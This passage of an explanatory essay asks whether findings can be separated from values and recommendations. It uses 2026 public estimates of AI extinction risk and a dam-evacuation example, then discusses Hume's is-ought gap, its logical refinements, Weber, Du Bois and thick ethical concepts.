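# Whether empirical claims and policy recommendations can be cleanly separated

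## Findings, values and recommendations

Expert advice usually has two parts: a description of the world, such as how fast a glacier is melting or how often a drug damages the liver, and a recommendation about what to do. Philosophers of science have disputed for more than a century whether experts can establish and state the description without judging what is good, fair or worthwhile. The dispute matters outside philosophy because most people who act on expert advice cannot check the description for themselves.

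### The warnings of September 2026

Artificial intelligence provided a public example in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread that CBS News quoted at length in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans. He also gave a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, a still-hypothetical AI more capable than the ablest people.

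Hubinger attached two qualifications that many retellings dropped. The figure was his own, and Financial Express pointed out that Anthropic had issued no such forecast. He also wrote in a follow-up that current models pose a low risk, International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. He was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better ones. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead who backed Coxon, also wrote that he was speaking in a personal capacity, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

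The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about the figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. He also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) that he repeated his call for stronger global regulation in the same interview.

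Others went further. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, said "We need to stop AI now" in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Coxon suggested that a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary. Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, wrote to the Prime Minister and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD asking for a treaty on superintelligence, and the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey planned to call for a treaty to pause it later in the month, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Some of the pressure predated the posts. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to work out ways of pacing AI development, and in August Senator Bernie Sanders had urged the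 companies' chief executives to pause.

### The missing premise

People made several kinds of statement that week. An *empirical claim* is a claim about how the world is, was or will be, and it can be tested against evidence. Hubinger's forecast is one. Coxon's report that his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is another, though a survey of them could confirm that they believe this without providing much evidence about AI. A *value judgment* is a claim or commitment about what is good, bad, fair, acceptable or worth its drawbacks. Coxon made one when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. A *policy recommendation* is a claim that a particular body should take a certain action, as when Jones asked governments for a treaty.

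A smaller case makes it easier to see how these fit together. Suppose an engineer writes in a report that a dam has a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and concludes that the authorities should clear the valley below it. As she has written it, the argument has one premise and a conclusion. Set out in full it needs more:

1. The dam has a 5% chance of failing within ten years.
2. If it fails while people live in the valley, hundreds of them will drown. Clearing the valley would prevent those deaths, would cost the residents their homes, and no cheaper measure would work.
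3. The authorities ought to remove a 5% chance of hundreds of deaths, even at the cost of the residents' homes.
4. So the authorities ought to clear the valley.

The engineer left out two different kinds of premise. She could defend the second premise with flood maps, a census and a survey of possible repairs. The third is the *value premise*, the value judgment that an argument needs to get from findings to a recommendation, and she could not establish it by inspecting the dam. A farmer whose family has worked the valley for generations could reject it without being mistaken about the dam. He may accept the first two premises but prefer living with a one-in-twenty chance of a flood to losing the farm.

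More arithmetic does not remove the need for a value judgment. If a failure has a 5% chance of happening and would kill 400 people, an engineer can calculate 20 expected deaths. That number is a useful finding, but someone still has to judge how many homes it is right to evacuate to prevent those deaths.

People often leave the value premise out because they expect everyone to share it. Hinton told the BBC, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, "We don't know what's going to happen. We should obviously be cautious." The second sentence follows from the first only with a premise like "ignorance about whether a technology will kill us is a reason for care", which Hinton replaces with "obviously". Hardly anyone would object to that premise, but being cautious requires very little. Krueger's call to stop AI now depends on a far more demanding premise about how much medicine,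 income and national advantage people should give up to reduce the danger, and that premise is not widely shared. Similarly, almost everybody will agree that a 5% risk justifies a second inspection of the dam, but they will disagree about whether it justifies evacuating the houses, as the engineer wants.

In his interview, Hinton came close to stating a value premise outright when he said that governments may disagree about much else but share a wish for humanity to survive. Jones wrote in his letter that the debate ran from the end of humanity to claims of marketing hype before the companies' stock-market listings, and that "Either way, governments must now step in," according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. If he meant this literally, his recommendation does not depend on Hubinger's 10% estimate. Refuting the estimate would then not weaken the case for a treaty, but Jones would need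 other premises to support it.

Writing out the argument also helps sort the objections. A villager who says that the engineer cannot know the figure is disputing premise 1, and the farmer is disputing premise 3. A neighbour who complains that she has frightened the children is judging her decision to publish, not disputing either premise. Hubinger's post drew all three kinds of complaint. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, attacked the basis of the number on the grounds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Gold also endorsed the software engineer Bryan Cantrill's view that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear, which is a value judgment about speaking and would apply even to a well-founded estimate. Industry figures who think that unnecessary guardrails would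 make the United States lose its lead are weighing the downsides of action differently. Some critics also questioned motives. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", with both companies about to sell shares to the public. Coxon replied, in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had left before any of his equity vested. Motive is a fair reason to examine a claim more closely, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the claim is true.

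### What a probability claims

The engineer's "5%" may be a frequency, meaning that about five of every hundred dams of this type and age fail within ten years. Or it may be a *degree of belief*, a measure of how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will). Someone who believes to degree 0.05 that the dam will fail should think £5 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it does. This betting example doesn't work for human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect, but a person can still expect extinction more or less strongly.

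Two competent people can hold different degrees of belief, but those degrees are not arbitrary. The chances that the dam fails and that it holds must add up to 1, and new evidence should change them in a definite way. Suppose an inspector finds seepage at the foot of the dam, which is four times as common in dams that go on to fail as in dams that do not. The engineer started with odds of 1 to 19 on failure. She multiplies by four and gets 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. The calculation is the same whether or not anyone lives in the valley.

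There is no population of past civilisations that built superintelligence, so Hubinger's figure can only be a degree of belief, and his sentence makes two claims at once. It is a report about Hubinger, true if he is sincere. It is also a forecast about AI, which may be well or badly founded whatever he sincerely thinks. The trouble with the forecast is that both inputs to a calculation like the engineer's are in dispute, the starting odds as much as the weight of each new piece of evidence. The spread of published estimates reflects this. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), listed the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. (They do not all mean the same thing by "doom", which accounts for some of the gap.)

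Gold's complaint therefore has merit. Nobody can check Hubinger's record on earlier extinction forecasts the way a town could check a dam inspector's record on earlier dams, so the estimate has weak support. But it is still an empirical claim rather than a value judgment, because further evidence could count for or against it.

A remark of Hinton's is a harder case for anyone who wants to keep the two apart. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had dismissed Hinton's own figure of 10% to 20% as based on neither science nor research. In October, in a Guardian interview that the Chinese site DoNews relayed in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and he compared it to a car that you would not get into if you were told it had a 10% chance of overturning. On this account,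 the number is partly a warning. His remark leaves open whether he first arrived at 10% to 20% and then repeated it to warn people, in which case his values played no part in the estimate, or whether he chose the number for its effect on listeners, in which case they did.

### Two sorts of values

"Values" in this debate include more than moral values. Scientists prefer hypotheses that fit the observations, agree with one another and predict new results correctly. These preferences rest on standards such as accuracy and consistency, which scientists can't get from measurements. Philosophers call standards that serve truth or understanding *epistemic values*, and distinguish them from moral, social and political values such as fairness, loyalty or the protection of life. Almost nobody thinks science could do without epistemic values, so proving that science involves them doesn't settle the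 questions about the dam or AI.

The *value-free ideal* is the norm that moral, social and political values should play no part in assessing evidence and accepting hypotheses. It applies only when the engineer decides what her measurements show. She may still choose to inspect this dam over another because people live below it, refuse on moral grounds to test it by filling the reservoir to the brim, and campaign for the residents once she has her result. When she interprets the measurements, she may favour the model that best predicted earlier failures, but she may not lower her estimate from 5% to 2% because the dam keeps the town in work, or raise it to 10% because the council ignores small numbers.

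### Three questions

People who ask whether one can separate findings from recommendations may be asking any of three things:

1. **Logic.** Does a recommendation ever follow from findings alone?
2. **Content.** Can anyone state and establish the findings without moral, social or political value judgments?
3. **Division of labour.** Can different people, or different documents, handle the findings and the recommendations?

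The questions of logic and content can have different answers. The dam argument suggests that the answer on logic is no, since the conclusion needed premise 3. One may accept this and still hold that premise 1 is free of value judgments, and that the engineer can and should reach her 5% figure without considering the valley. This view is the *strict division*. Its opponents defend *entanglement*, the view that some empirical claims require value judgments even before anybody recommends anything. They might ask, for instance, what the engineer counted as a "failure" and why she thought her evidence good enough to publish.

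Experts and decision-makers can divide their work without first settling whether findings can be free of values. A mayor can take the 5% figure from the engineer and make the decision herself even if a value judgment went into it, especially if the engineer says which one. Even when findings are entirely free of values, they may be published alongside the author's recommendations, and readers may then accept the advice because of the measurements.

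During the COVID-19 pandemic, people conflated findings, values and recommendations under the slogan "trust the science". They used it to defend estimates of how the virus spread, to present those estimates as free of value judgments, and to give the scientists who made them the final say on closing schools. As a result, a parent who accepted the estimates but put more weight on lost schooling could look like someone who rejected science.

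The British government later tried something closer to a division of labour on AI. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Burnham himself made the recommendation, asking other countries to agree on four guardrails, and he had the Institute publish its briefing to him as a separate letter. The split was incomplete, because 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the Institute would also publish details of new international standards for AI, and standards are recommendations about what developers ought to do.

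## Why facts alone do not yield a recommendation

The engineer's argument for clearing the valley had a gap until she added a premise about which risks the authorities ought to remove. One example doesn't prove that every argument from findings to a recommendation has such a gap. *Hume's law* is the general claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. It is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who discussed the matter in one paragraph. Logicians have since found that the law is false as stated, although repaired versions hold.

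### Hume's paragraph

In the last paragraph of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume noted that writers on morality would reason for a while about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". He called the change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence" (of the greatest importance). Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted these writers to explain how they could deduce it from other relations "which are entirely different from it".

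Before his paragraph on "ought" in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume gives two reasons for expecting attempts to deduce an "ought" from an "is" to fail. First, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, decisions and thoughts, but no vice until he looks inward and finds his own disapproval. Second, Hume argues that morality moves people to act and reason alone never does, so people cannot get their morality from reason alone. One can reject both arguments and still accept the paragraph on "ought", which is about deduction.

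How much Hume's law rules out depends on what counts as a deduction. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), uses the example of Fritz, who is a bachelor and therefore has no wife. The inference is not valid by its form alone, because "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. It becomes valid once somebody adds the definition of a bachelor. Pigden argues that Hume was denying only that logic alone, without definitions, can get us from "is" to "ought". Hume's contemporaries took it for granted that a valid conclusion contains nothing that was missing from the premises, which would explain why he felt no need to argue for the point. He also defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, so he can hardly have thought moral words indefinable. On this reading, Hume's law leaves open the possibility of getting from "is" to "ought" with the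 help of a definition.

### Prior's tea-drinkers

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior had endorsed a form of the law in 1949. In 1960 he attacked it with an argument about tea. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, his review of a book of that name by the philosopher Gillian Russell, gives a simplified version. It begins with an ordinary fact:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

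This is valid. An "either … or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true, so anyone who accepts line 1 has to accept line 2, however mad the other half is. Prior then used the same sentence as a premise:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid as well, since ruling out one half leaves the other.

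Hume's law has a counterexample whether or not the "either … or" sentence is a moral claim. If it is, the argument that starts from English tea-drinking goes from a plain fact to a moral claim. If it isn't, the argument that ends with the shooting reaches a moral claim from premises that contain none.

Nobody could use the two arguments together to justify a shooting, because the only support for the "either … or" sentence was that the English drink tea, and the argument for shooting people needs the premise that the English don't. But Hume's law is a claim about every valid argument, so even a silly exception refutes it.

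Some logicians would rather give up one of the inferences because they think irrelevant material should not enter a proof. Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024), points out that the problem remains even if we reject the step that rules out one half of the "either … or" sentence. The argument assumes only that the denial of a non-moral claim is also non-moral. If the "either … or" sentence is non-moral, so is its denial. That denial entails that it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so this claim must also be non-moral if Hume's law holds. Its own denial must then be non-moral too, and that denial amounts to the claim that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

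### Repairing the law

Most defenders have kept the logic and restated the law. Pigden's own restatement, from 1989, starts from the fact that the argument from English tea-drinking is still valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "are hedgehogs". He proved that if a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, it can be swapped for any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid. Such a word is *vacuous*, and the amended law is that nobody can deduce a non-vacuous "ought" from an "is". In the dam example, if "the authorities ought to clear the valley" followed from the engineer's findings alone, then "the authorities forgot to clear the valley" would follow too, and it plainly does not.

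Pigden's repair covers words like "hedgehog", but not logical words like "all" and "not", whose meaning logicians hold fixed. Many logicians treat "ought" as a logical word too, with its own rules (for example, whatever is obligatory is also permissible). To apply the repair to "ought", Pigden has to deny that their systems are really logic. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, expects this restriction to put many logicians off.

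Russell and Restall (2010), in *Barriers to Implication*, started from claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as the claim that one cannot deduce a statement about the future from statements about the past. Prior's trick works against these claims too. In an example of Pigden's, "Moore was an Apostle" (a member of a Cambridge discussion society) entails "Either Moore was an Apostle or there will be a climate change catastrophe". No one concludes from this that Moore's membership can settle what will happen to the climate. The sensible response is to state the claim about past and future more carefully, and Russell and Restall looked for a way to do this that would also work for "ought".

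Russell and Restall use *models*, which are sets of possible worlds (complete ways things might be), with one world marked as actual and some marked as morally satisfactory. "The authorities ought to clear the valley" is true in a model if they clear it in every satisfactory world. A sentence is *descriptive* if changing only which worlds count as satisfactory can never turn it from true to false. It is *normative* if, in every model where it is true, changing which worlds are satisfactory or adding new worlds could make it false. They argued that, in a language with no word for "necessarily", no consistent set of descriptive sentences entails a normative one.

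Prior offered a false choice, because on these definitions his "either … or" sentence is neither descriptive nor normative. It is not descriptive, because a change of ideals can make it false in a model where the English don't drink tea. But in a model where they do drink tea, no change of ideals can make it false, so it is not normative either.

Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that too many sentences fall into this gap. "Every citizen ought to vote" is clearly a moral claim. Yet it is true of a country with no citizens, whatever the ideals, so it counts as neither descriptive nor normative, and the theorem does not rule out that facts entail it. This matters for policy because many recommendations are conditional, and a conditional such as "If a dam is this likely to fail, the authorities ought to clear the land below it"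 falls into the same gap.

Russell's later version fixes this by counting a sentence as normative if it is true in at least one model where a change of ideals would make it false. This definition covers the citizens, the rule about dams and Prior's sentence, but it requires an exception. Descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion *unless*, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true through every change of ideals. To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model with true premises in which some change of ideals makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they are still true after the change. The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

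The exception covers every valid argument from facts to a norm. If descriptive premises are true, they stay true however the ideals change, and so does anything they entail. The theorem therefore can't have a counterexample. It shows that facts can entail only those norms that hold on every set of ideals the facts leave open.

The findings do not entail the recommendation to clear the valley. In the engineer's ideal worlds the authorities clear the valley, while in the farmer's his family stays and accepts the risk. If we replace her ideals with his, the 5%, the flood maps and the number of houses stay the same, but "the authorities ought to clear the valley" goes from true to false.

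The proof assumes that one can vary the ideals while holding the facts fixed. Philosophers who think natural facts determine moral facts may object that this is impossible. Pigden replies that even if certain facts necessarily bring a duty with them, the sentence connecting the two is not a truth of logic, so an argument that relies on it must include it as a premise.

Hume's law doesn't support the view that values are mere opinion, though many people have taken it that way. As Pigden notes, the same kind of proof shows that claims about the future don't follow from claims about the past, and nobody infers from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false. The engineer's forecast doesn't follow logically from her data any more than her recommendation does, so a sceptic who dismisses the recommendation for that reason would have to dismiss the forecast too. The forecast needs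 an assumption that dams will go on behaving as they have, and the recommendation also needs a judgment about acceptable risk. The assumption and the judgment may both be reasonable, and she should state them.

### Promises and impossibilities

If logic alone cannot take anyone from "is" to "ought", perhaps the meanings of words can. The American philosopher John Searle argued in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) that promising is a case of this. His derivation runs roughly as follows:

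1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle granted that the steps need support. Jones must have been speaking in earnest and in a language he understood, but those are matters of fact. Searle considered the move from 2 to 3 true by definition, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. The later steps hold "other things being equal", which allows for emergencies. He maintained that none of these additions is a value judgment.

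Like the argument about Fritz, the derivation needs a definition, so it is consistent with the theorems, but it challenges the wider idea that facts and definitions together never yield an "ought". R. M. Hare replied in *The Promising Game* (1964) that the supposed definition contains a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises, which anyone who uses "promise" in Searle's sense has already accepted. Duelling shows why Hare has the better argument. A historian can establish that the code of honour obliged a gentleman to fight when challenged without settling whether he really ought to have fought, and can describe the code perfectly while thinking it barbaric. One can describe promising with the same detachment, though the detachment is harder to notice because nearly everybody endorses the practice.

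Searle's derivation of an "ought" from an "is" has a counterpart in policy. Suppose a statute requires the authorities to clear the land below any dam with more than a 1% chance of failing within ten years. Given the engineer's estimate of 5%, the authorities have a legal duty to clear the land. But the legislators made a value judgment when they chose 1%, and the farmer can still argue that they chose badly.

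The other apparent bridge is the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a person ought to do something, then she is able to do it. It follows that if she is unable to do it, she has no duty to do it. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this seems to let us derive a claim about duty directly from a fact. For example, if the only road has washed away and nobody can move the residents before Friday, the authorities have no duty to move them before then.

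Here a finding does settle a question about what someone ought to do. Russell treats it as a clear case of her exception, because if there is no possible world in which the residents leave by Friday, no choice of ideal worlds can include one. Her system also yields positive results, such as that whatever is unavoidable is obligatory. (Logicians have long disputed whether it makes sense to call it obligatory that 2 + 2 = 4, as Vranas notes.) But findings of this kind only rule out options. They do not help anyone choose between the remaining options, which are usually the subject of a policy debate.

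The claim that a policy is impossible can be factual or a value judgment, depending on what "impossible" means. Someone who calls a worldwide pause on AI development impossible may mean that no inspector could detect a hidden data centre. If that is true, it rules out a duty to enforce such a pause by inspection. The speaker may instead mean that governments will refuse, but refusing to do something does not remove a duty to do it. Or the speaker may mean that a pause would require too great a sacrifice, which is a value judgment worded as a fact.

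### The case for keeping values out

Hume's law concerns arguments, and an engineer could accept it while still letting her sympathies influence her estimate. The strict division is a norm against doing that, so it needs a defence of its own. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known one. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in the social sciences, he set out what a scientist can do for a person who has an aim. She can tell him whether his means will work, and so whether he can achieve his aim at all. She can work out the side effects, and so what he would lose, among other things he cares about, if he succeeded. She can also identify the principles behind his various aims and check whether they conflict, but Weber held that he has to make the choice himself.

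Experts can still contribute a great deal. An engineer who says "If the authorities want to be sure that a flood drowns nobody, they will have to clear the valley" is making an empirical claim, although it sounds like advice. She may also report that the authorities do want to be sure of this, but she still won't have established that they ought to clear the valley. Similarly, a toxicologist who knows the fatal dose of a poison, and knows that a poisoner wants to kill someone, has not established that the poisoner ought to administer it.

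In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber imagined telling a committed syndicalist, a revolutionary who relies on strikes and direct action, that his tactics will strengthen the reactionaries and hurt his own class. Weber thought the man could be right about all the consequences and still be unmoved, if his aim is to keep the flame of protest alive. Critics have objected that Weber gave up too early on reasoning about ends, since people do sometimes change their aims after hearing a good argument. The strict division can survive this objection because it requires only that measurements do not settle the choice of ends. Ethical argument may still help a great deal in choosing them.

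Weber also had a moral reason for restraint. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, he observed that students have to sit and listen while their professor talks, and he thought it irresponsible for a professor to use that advantage to press his politics on them. In his view, professors could still argue for their politics at public meetings, where people can answer back.

W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and campaigner for Black civil rights, reached a similar norm for different reasons. He was studying Black Americans at a time when many white scholars decided their conclusions before writing about them. In *The Study of the Negro Problems* (1898), he insisted that "the aim of science itself is simple truth" and warned that scholars who made social reform their immediate aim would fail at both science and reform. In *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2018),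 the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright reconstructed two arguments from Du Bois's reasoning.

One argument for the value-free ideal is that the public will rely on research, and keep paying for it, only if people believe researchers are trying to find out what is true. If citizens suspect that scientists adjust their findings to promote a cause, opponents of that cause have a reason to ignore even the accurate findings. The other argument is about who should use the results. Du Bois thought democracies make better decisions when everyone takes part, because each person knows things about their own life and hardships that no official knows. An engineer who nudges her figure upwards to get the valley cleared takes part of the decision away from the farmer, who knows better than she does what losing the farm would mean. Gregor Betz later defended the value-free ideal on democratic grounds too.

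Value-free science can be defended by appealing to democracy without contradiction, even though democracy is a value. The appeal gives scientists a reason to adopt a rule about how they weigh evidence, much as a judge may have moral reasons for ignoring her own sympathies in court. The argument is more open to challenge on its factual assumptions, which are that scientists can keep their values out of their assessments and that the public will notice and trust them more for it. If either assumption is wrong, the argument loses much of its force. Du Bois's own confidence did not last. In *Dusk of Dawn* (1940) he recalled the lynching of Sam Hose in Georgia in 1899 and wrote that he could not remain a detached scientist while such things were happening. He had also found less demand for his research than he had assumed.

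Defenders of the strict division also worry about wishful thinking. That it would be good for the dam to hold is no evidence that it will. The principle that "ought" implies "can" makes this mistake tempting, because it allows a valid argument from "we ought to save everyone in the valley" to "we can save everyone in the valley". But anyone who doubts that a rescue is possible has the same reason to doubt the duty, and should find out whether it is possible before deciding. Trofim Lysenko's theories of inheritance are the usual cautionary example. The Soviet authorities favoured them partly because they suited official doctrine, and suppressed the genetics that contradicted them.

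The risk of wishful thinking is a strong reason not to count values as evidence. It is a weaker reason to keep values out of research altogether, since a person can want an estimate that isn't wishful precisely because they care a great deal about the families in the valley.

### What the theorems take for granted

The engineer's recommendation needs a value premise, but her 5% figure may also depend on value judgments. In Russell's proof, a letter such as *p* stands for a sentence whose truth does not depend on the ideals, because Russell set up the models that way. To apply the proof to an English sentence, someone must first decide whether the sentence is of that kind. Even with "The dam will fail", the engineer has to decide whether a leak that ruins one field counts as a failure. Words like "cruel" are harder to classify because they seem to describe and condemn at once, and some philosophers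 have proposed them as a bridge from "is" to "ought".

The theorems also concern what follows from a sentence, regardless of why someone accepts it. Suppose the engineer calculates 4% but writes 5% because she is afraid for the children in the valley. Her sentence is still descriptive, and Hume's law still applies to it, even though her values influenced the number.

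## Words that describe and judge at once

A prison inspector writes in her report, "The guard was cruel to the prisoner." This is in some ways a description, because she watched what the guard did and a recording could prove her wrong. But calling him cruel also condemns him, so she doesn't need to add that he behaved badly. Either findings like hers can include a value judgment, or they are value judgments, and so is much of what historians and psychologists write.

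### Thick concepts

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty *thick* in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where his examples include treachery, brutality and courage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to him. Whether an act was treacherous depends on what somebody did, but people who call it that usually mean to condemn it. *Thin* concepts such as good, right and ought evaluate without describing. In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) explain the contrast by what a listener learns. Someone told that an act was courageous learns that the agent accepted some harm or danger, but would learn nothing else about the act if told only that it was right.

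Thick concepts are central to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), whose main example is "cruel". A parent who calls her child's teacher very cruel criticises him both as a teacher and as a man. A historian can use the same concept to explain events, for instance by writing that a regime's cruelties provoked several rebellions. Putnam concluded that nobody can sort all statements into either facts or values.

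Salis, in *Putnam's Alethic Pluralism and the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, points out that Putnam accepted a modest distinction between ethical judgments and other judgments, which is useful in some contexts. He rejected the *dichotomy*, the doctrine that every statement is either factual or evaluative, never both, and that ethics has nothing to do with matters of fact. One of his reasons was practical. Nubiola (2007), in *Dichotomies and Artifacts*, quotes his complaint that the dichotomy works as "a discussion-stopper", because people stop giving reasons for or against a claim once they have labelled it a value judgment.

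A defender of the strict division can accept thick concepts if speakers can separate the description in them from the judgment. The inspector would then describe what the guard did in neutral words, and either add her condemnation separately or leave it out.

### The outsider who cannot go on

Putnam gave two counterexamples, which Elstein and Hurka quote, to the view that calling an act "cruel" means that it causes deep suffering and is bad for doing so. Surgeons who operated before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. And a person who debauches a youngster to stop him from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Changing the definition to "unnecessary suffering" might exclude the surgeons, but somebody would then have to judge which suffering is necessary.

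The South African-born philosopher John McDowell had already argued in 1981 that no such patch will work for concepts like this. Applied to "cruel", his argument runs:

1. If "cruel" means a neutral description plus a condemnation, the description alone settles which acts are cruel.
2. An outsider could then master the description, ignore the condemnation, and predict which new acts people would call cruel.
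3. No outsider could do this without trying to understand what people find so bad about cruel acts.
4. So "cruel" does not mean a neutral description plus a condemnation.

A visitor to a village might have a list of fifty acts that the villagers call cruel, such as beating a dog, mocking a boy's stammer and leaving a worried parent's letter unanswered. Then a doctor tells a dying man how long he has left, though the man has asked not to know. To decide whether this is cruel too, the visitor could search the list for a common physical feature, but would find none that helps. A villager would ask whether the doctor cared how the news would affect the man, because she understands why people mind cruelty.

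McDowell's conclusion is weaker than some summaries suggest. He said explicitly that the outsider need not *share* the community's attitude, and need only begin to make sense of it. So even if the argument succeeds, a social scientist can report what a community calls cruel without agreeing, much as the historian could describe duelling. She needs moral understanding to do this, but the strict division allows that. The problem arises when she writes in her own voice that cruel guards provoke riots, because she then has to decide for herself which guards are cruel.

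### Taking the words apart

R. M. Hare, Searle's critic in the dispute over promising, thought that speakers can separate the description in a thick word from the commendation or condemnation. On his view, a person who rejects the condemnation can find a neutral word for the same acts. Simon Blackburn, another British philosopher, treats the evaluation as an attitude that the speaker expresses. A man who calls somebody fat with a sneer adds contempt to a description that others could use without it. Blackburn answered the puzzle of the outsider by arguing that a group may share a reaction without being able to say what else unites the things that provoke it. For example, nobody can state in neutral terms what all funny remarks have in common, but few people conclude that the remarks have a property of funniness that no neutral account could capture.

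Blackburn's reply is convincing for single cases. The inspector can always replace "cruel" with what she saw, such as "He kept the prisoner awake for four nights and told a colleague that it amused him." The reply is less convincing for a generalisation like "Cruel guards provoke riots", because cruel acts may have no neutral description in common. If McDowell is right, a researcher who replaces "cruel" with a list of acts will be studying something slightly different. This problem affects scientists more than the inspector because they mostly want generalisations.

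Elstein and Hurka concede that the argument about the outsider defeats an analysis in which a neutral description fixes exactly which acts count. They reply that this is just the simplest kind, and they offer two others that use only thin concepts and descriptions.

A word's description can fix the type of feature that matters while leaving the exact feature open. For example, to call a distribution of goods "just" is to say that it is good because of some feature of how it shares the goods out. An egalitarian thinks the relevant feature is equality, and her opponent thinks it is a match between reward and merit. They disagree about a single concept, and neither is misusing the word. Someone who calls helping a stranger "distributively just" is misusing it, because that is not a way of sharing things out.

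On the other analysis, the description itself includes a second evaluation. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm or danger for the sake of goods that outweigh it. Refusing to give an armed robber a nickel is foolhardy, since a nickel isn't worth a life. Telling courage from foolhardiness therefore requires judging which goals are worth the risk. Cruelty works in a similar way. Suppose that being cruel means causing some evil because one wants it or is indifferent to it. The surgeons neither wanted their patients' pain nor were indifferent to it, so they were not cruel. The debaucher was cruel if the waste of a great talent is an evil.

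The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, arguing that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough for a neutral concept that can stand alone. Elstein and Hurka agree that it is enough for *some* neutral concept, but not for one that covers the same cases as the original term. The descriptive part of "distributively just" picks out distributions, and one still has to judge which are good.

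This is a good answer to McDowell, but it supports the strict division less than it may seem to. Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can tell which acts are cruel without making evaluations, and they show where those evaluations enter. A researcher who wants to know whether cruel guards provoke riots can now see that she must decide which outcomes are evils before she can call any guard cruel, and she can state that decision.

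In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Pekka Väyrynen argues that a thick word conveys approval or disapproval through the way people normally use it, not through its meaning. Part of his evidence is how people speak when they reject the judgment a word conveys. A woman who sees nothing wrong with explicit sexual display will not call a cabaret lewd, but she will also hesitate to say that it is *not* lewd, because listeners would infer that she thinks a more explicit show would be bad. If the condemnation were part of what "lewd" literally means, she could reject it by saying that the show is not lewd. The disapproval also varies with the setting, as one would expect if it depended on use. Friends at a carnival, for example, can call a show lewd to recommend it.

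If Väyrynen is right, "The guard was cruel" could be true or false without any verdict in its content, which helps the inspector. But his argument is about the overall verdict, and somebody may still have to judge which harms are evils before applying the word. Readers of a public document will also take the inspector to have condemned the guard, whether the condemnation is part of the word's meaning or comes from how people usually use it.

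### Putnam's other argument

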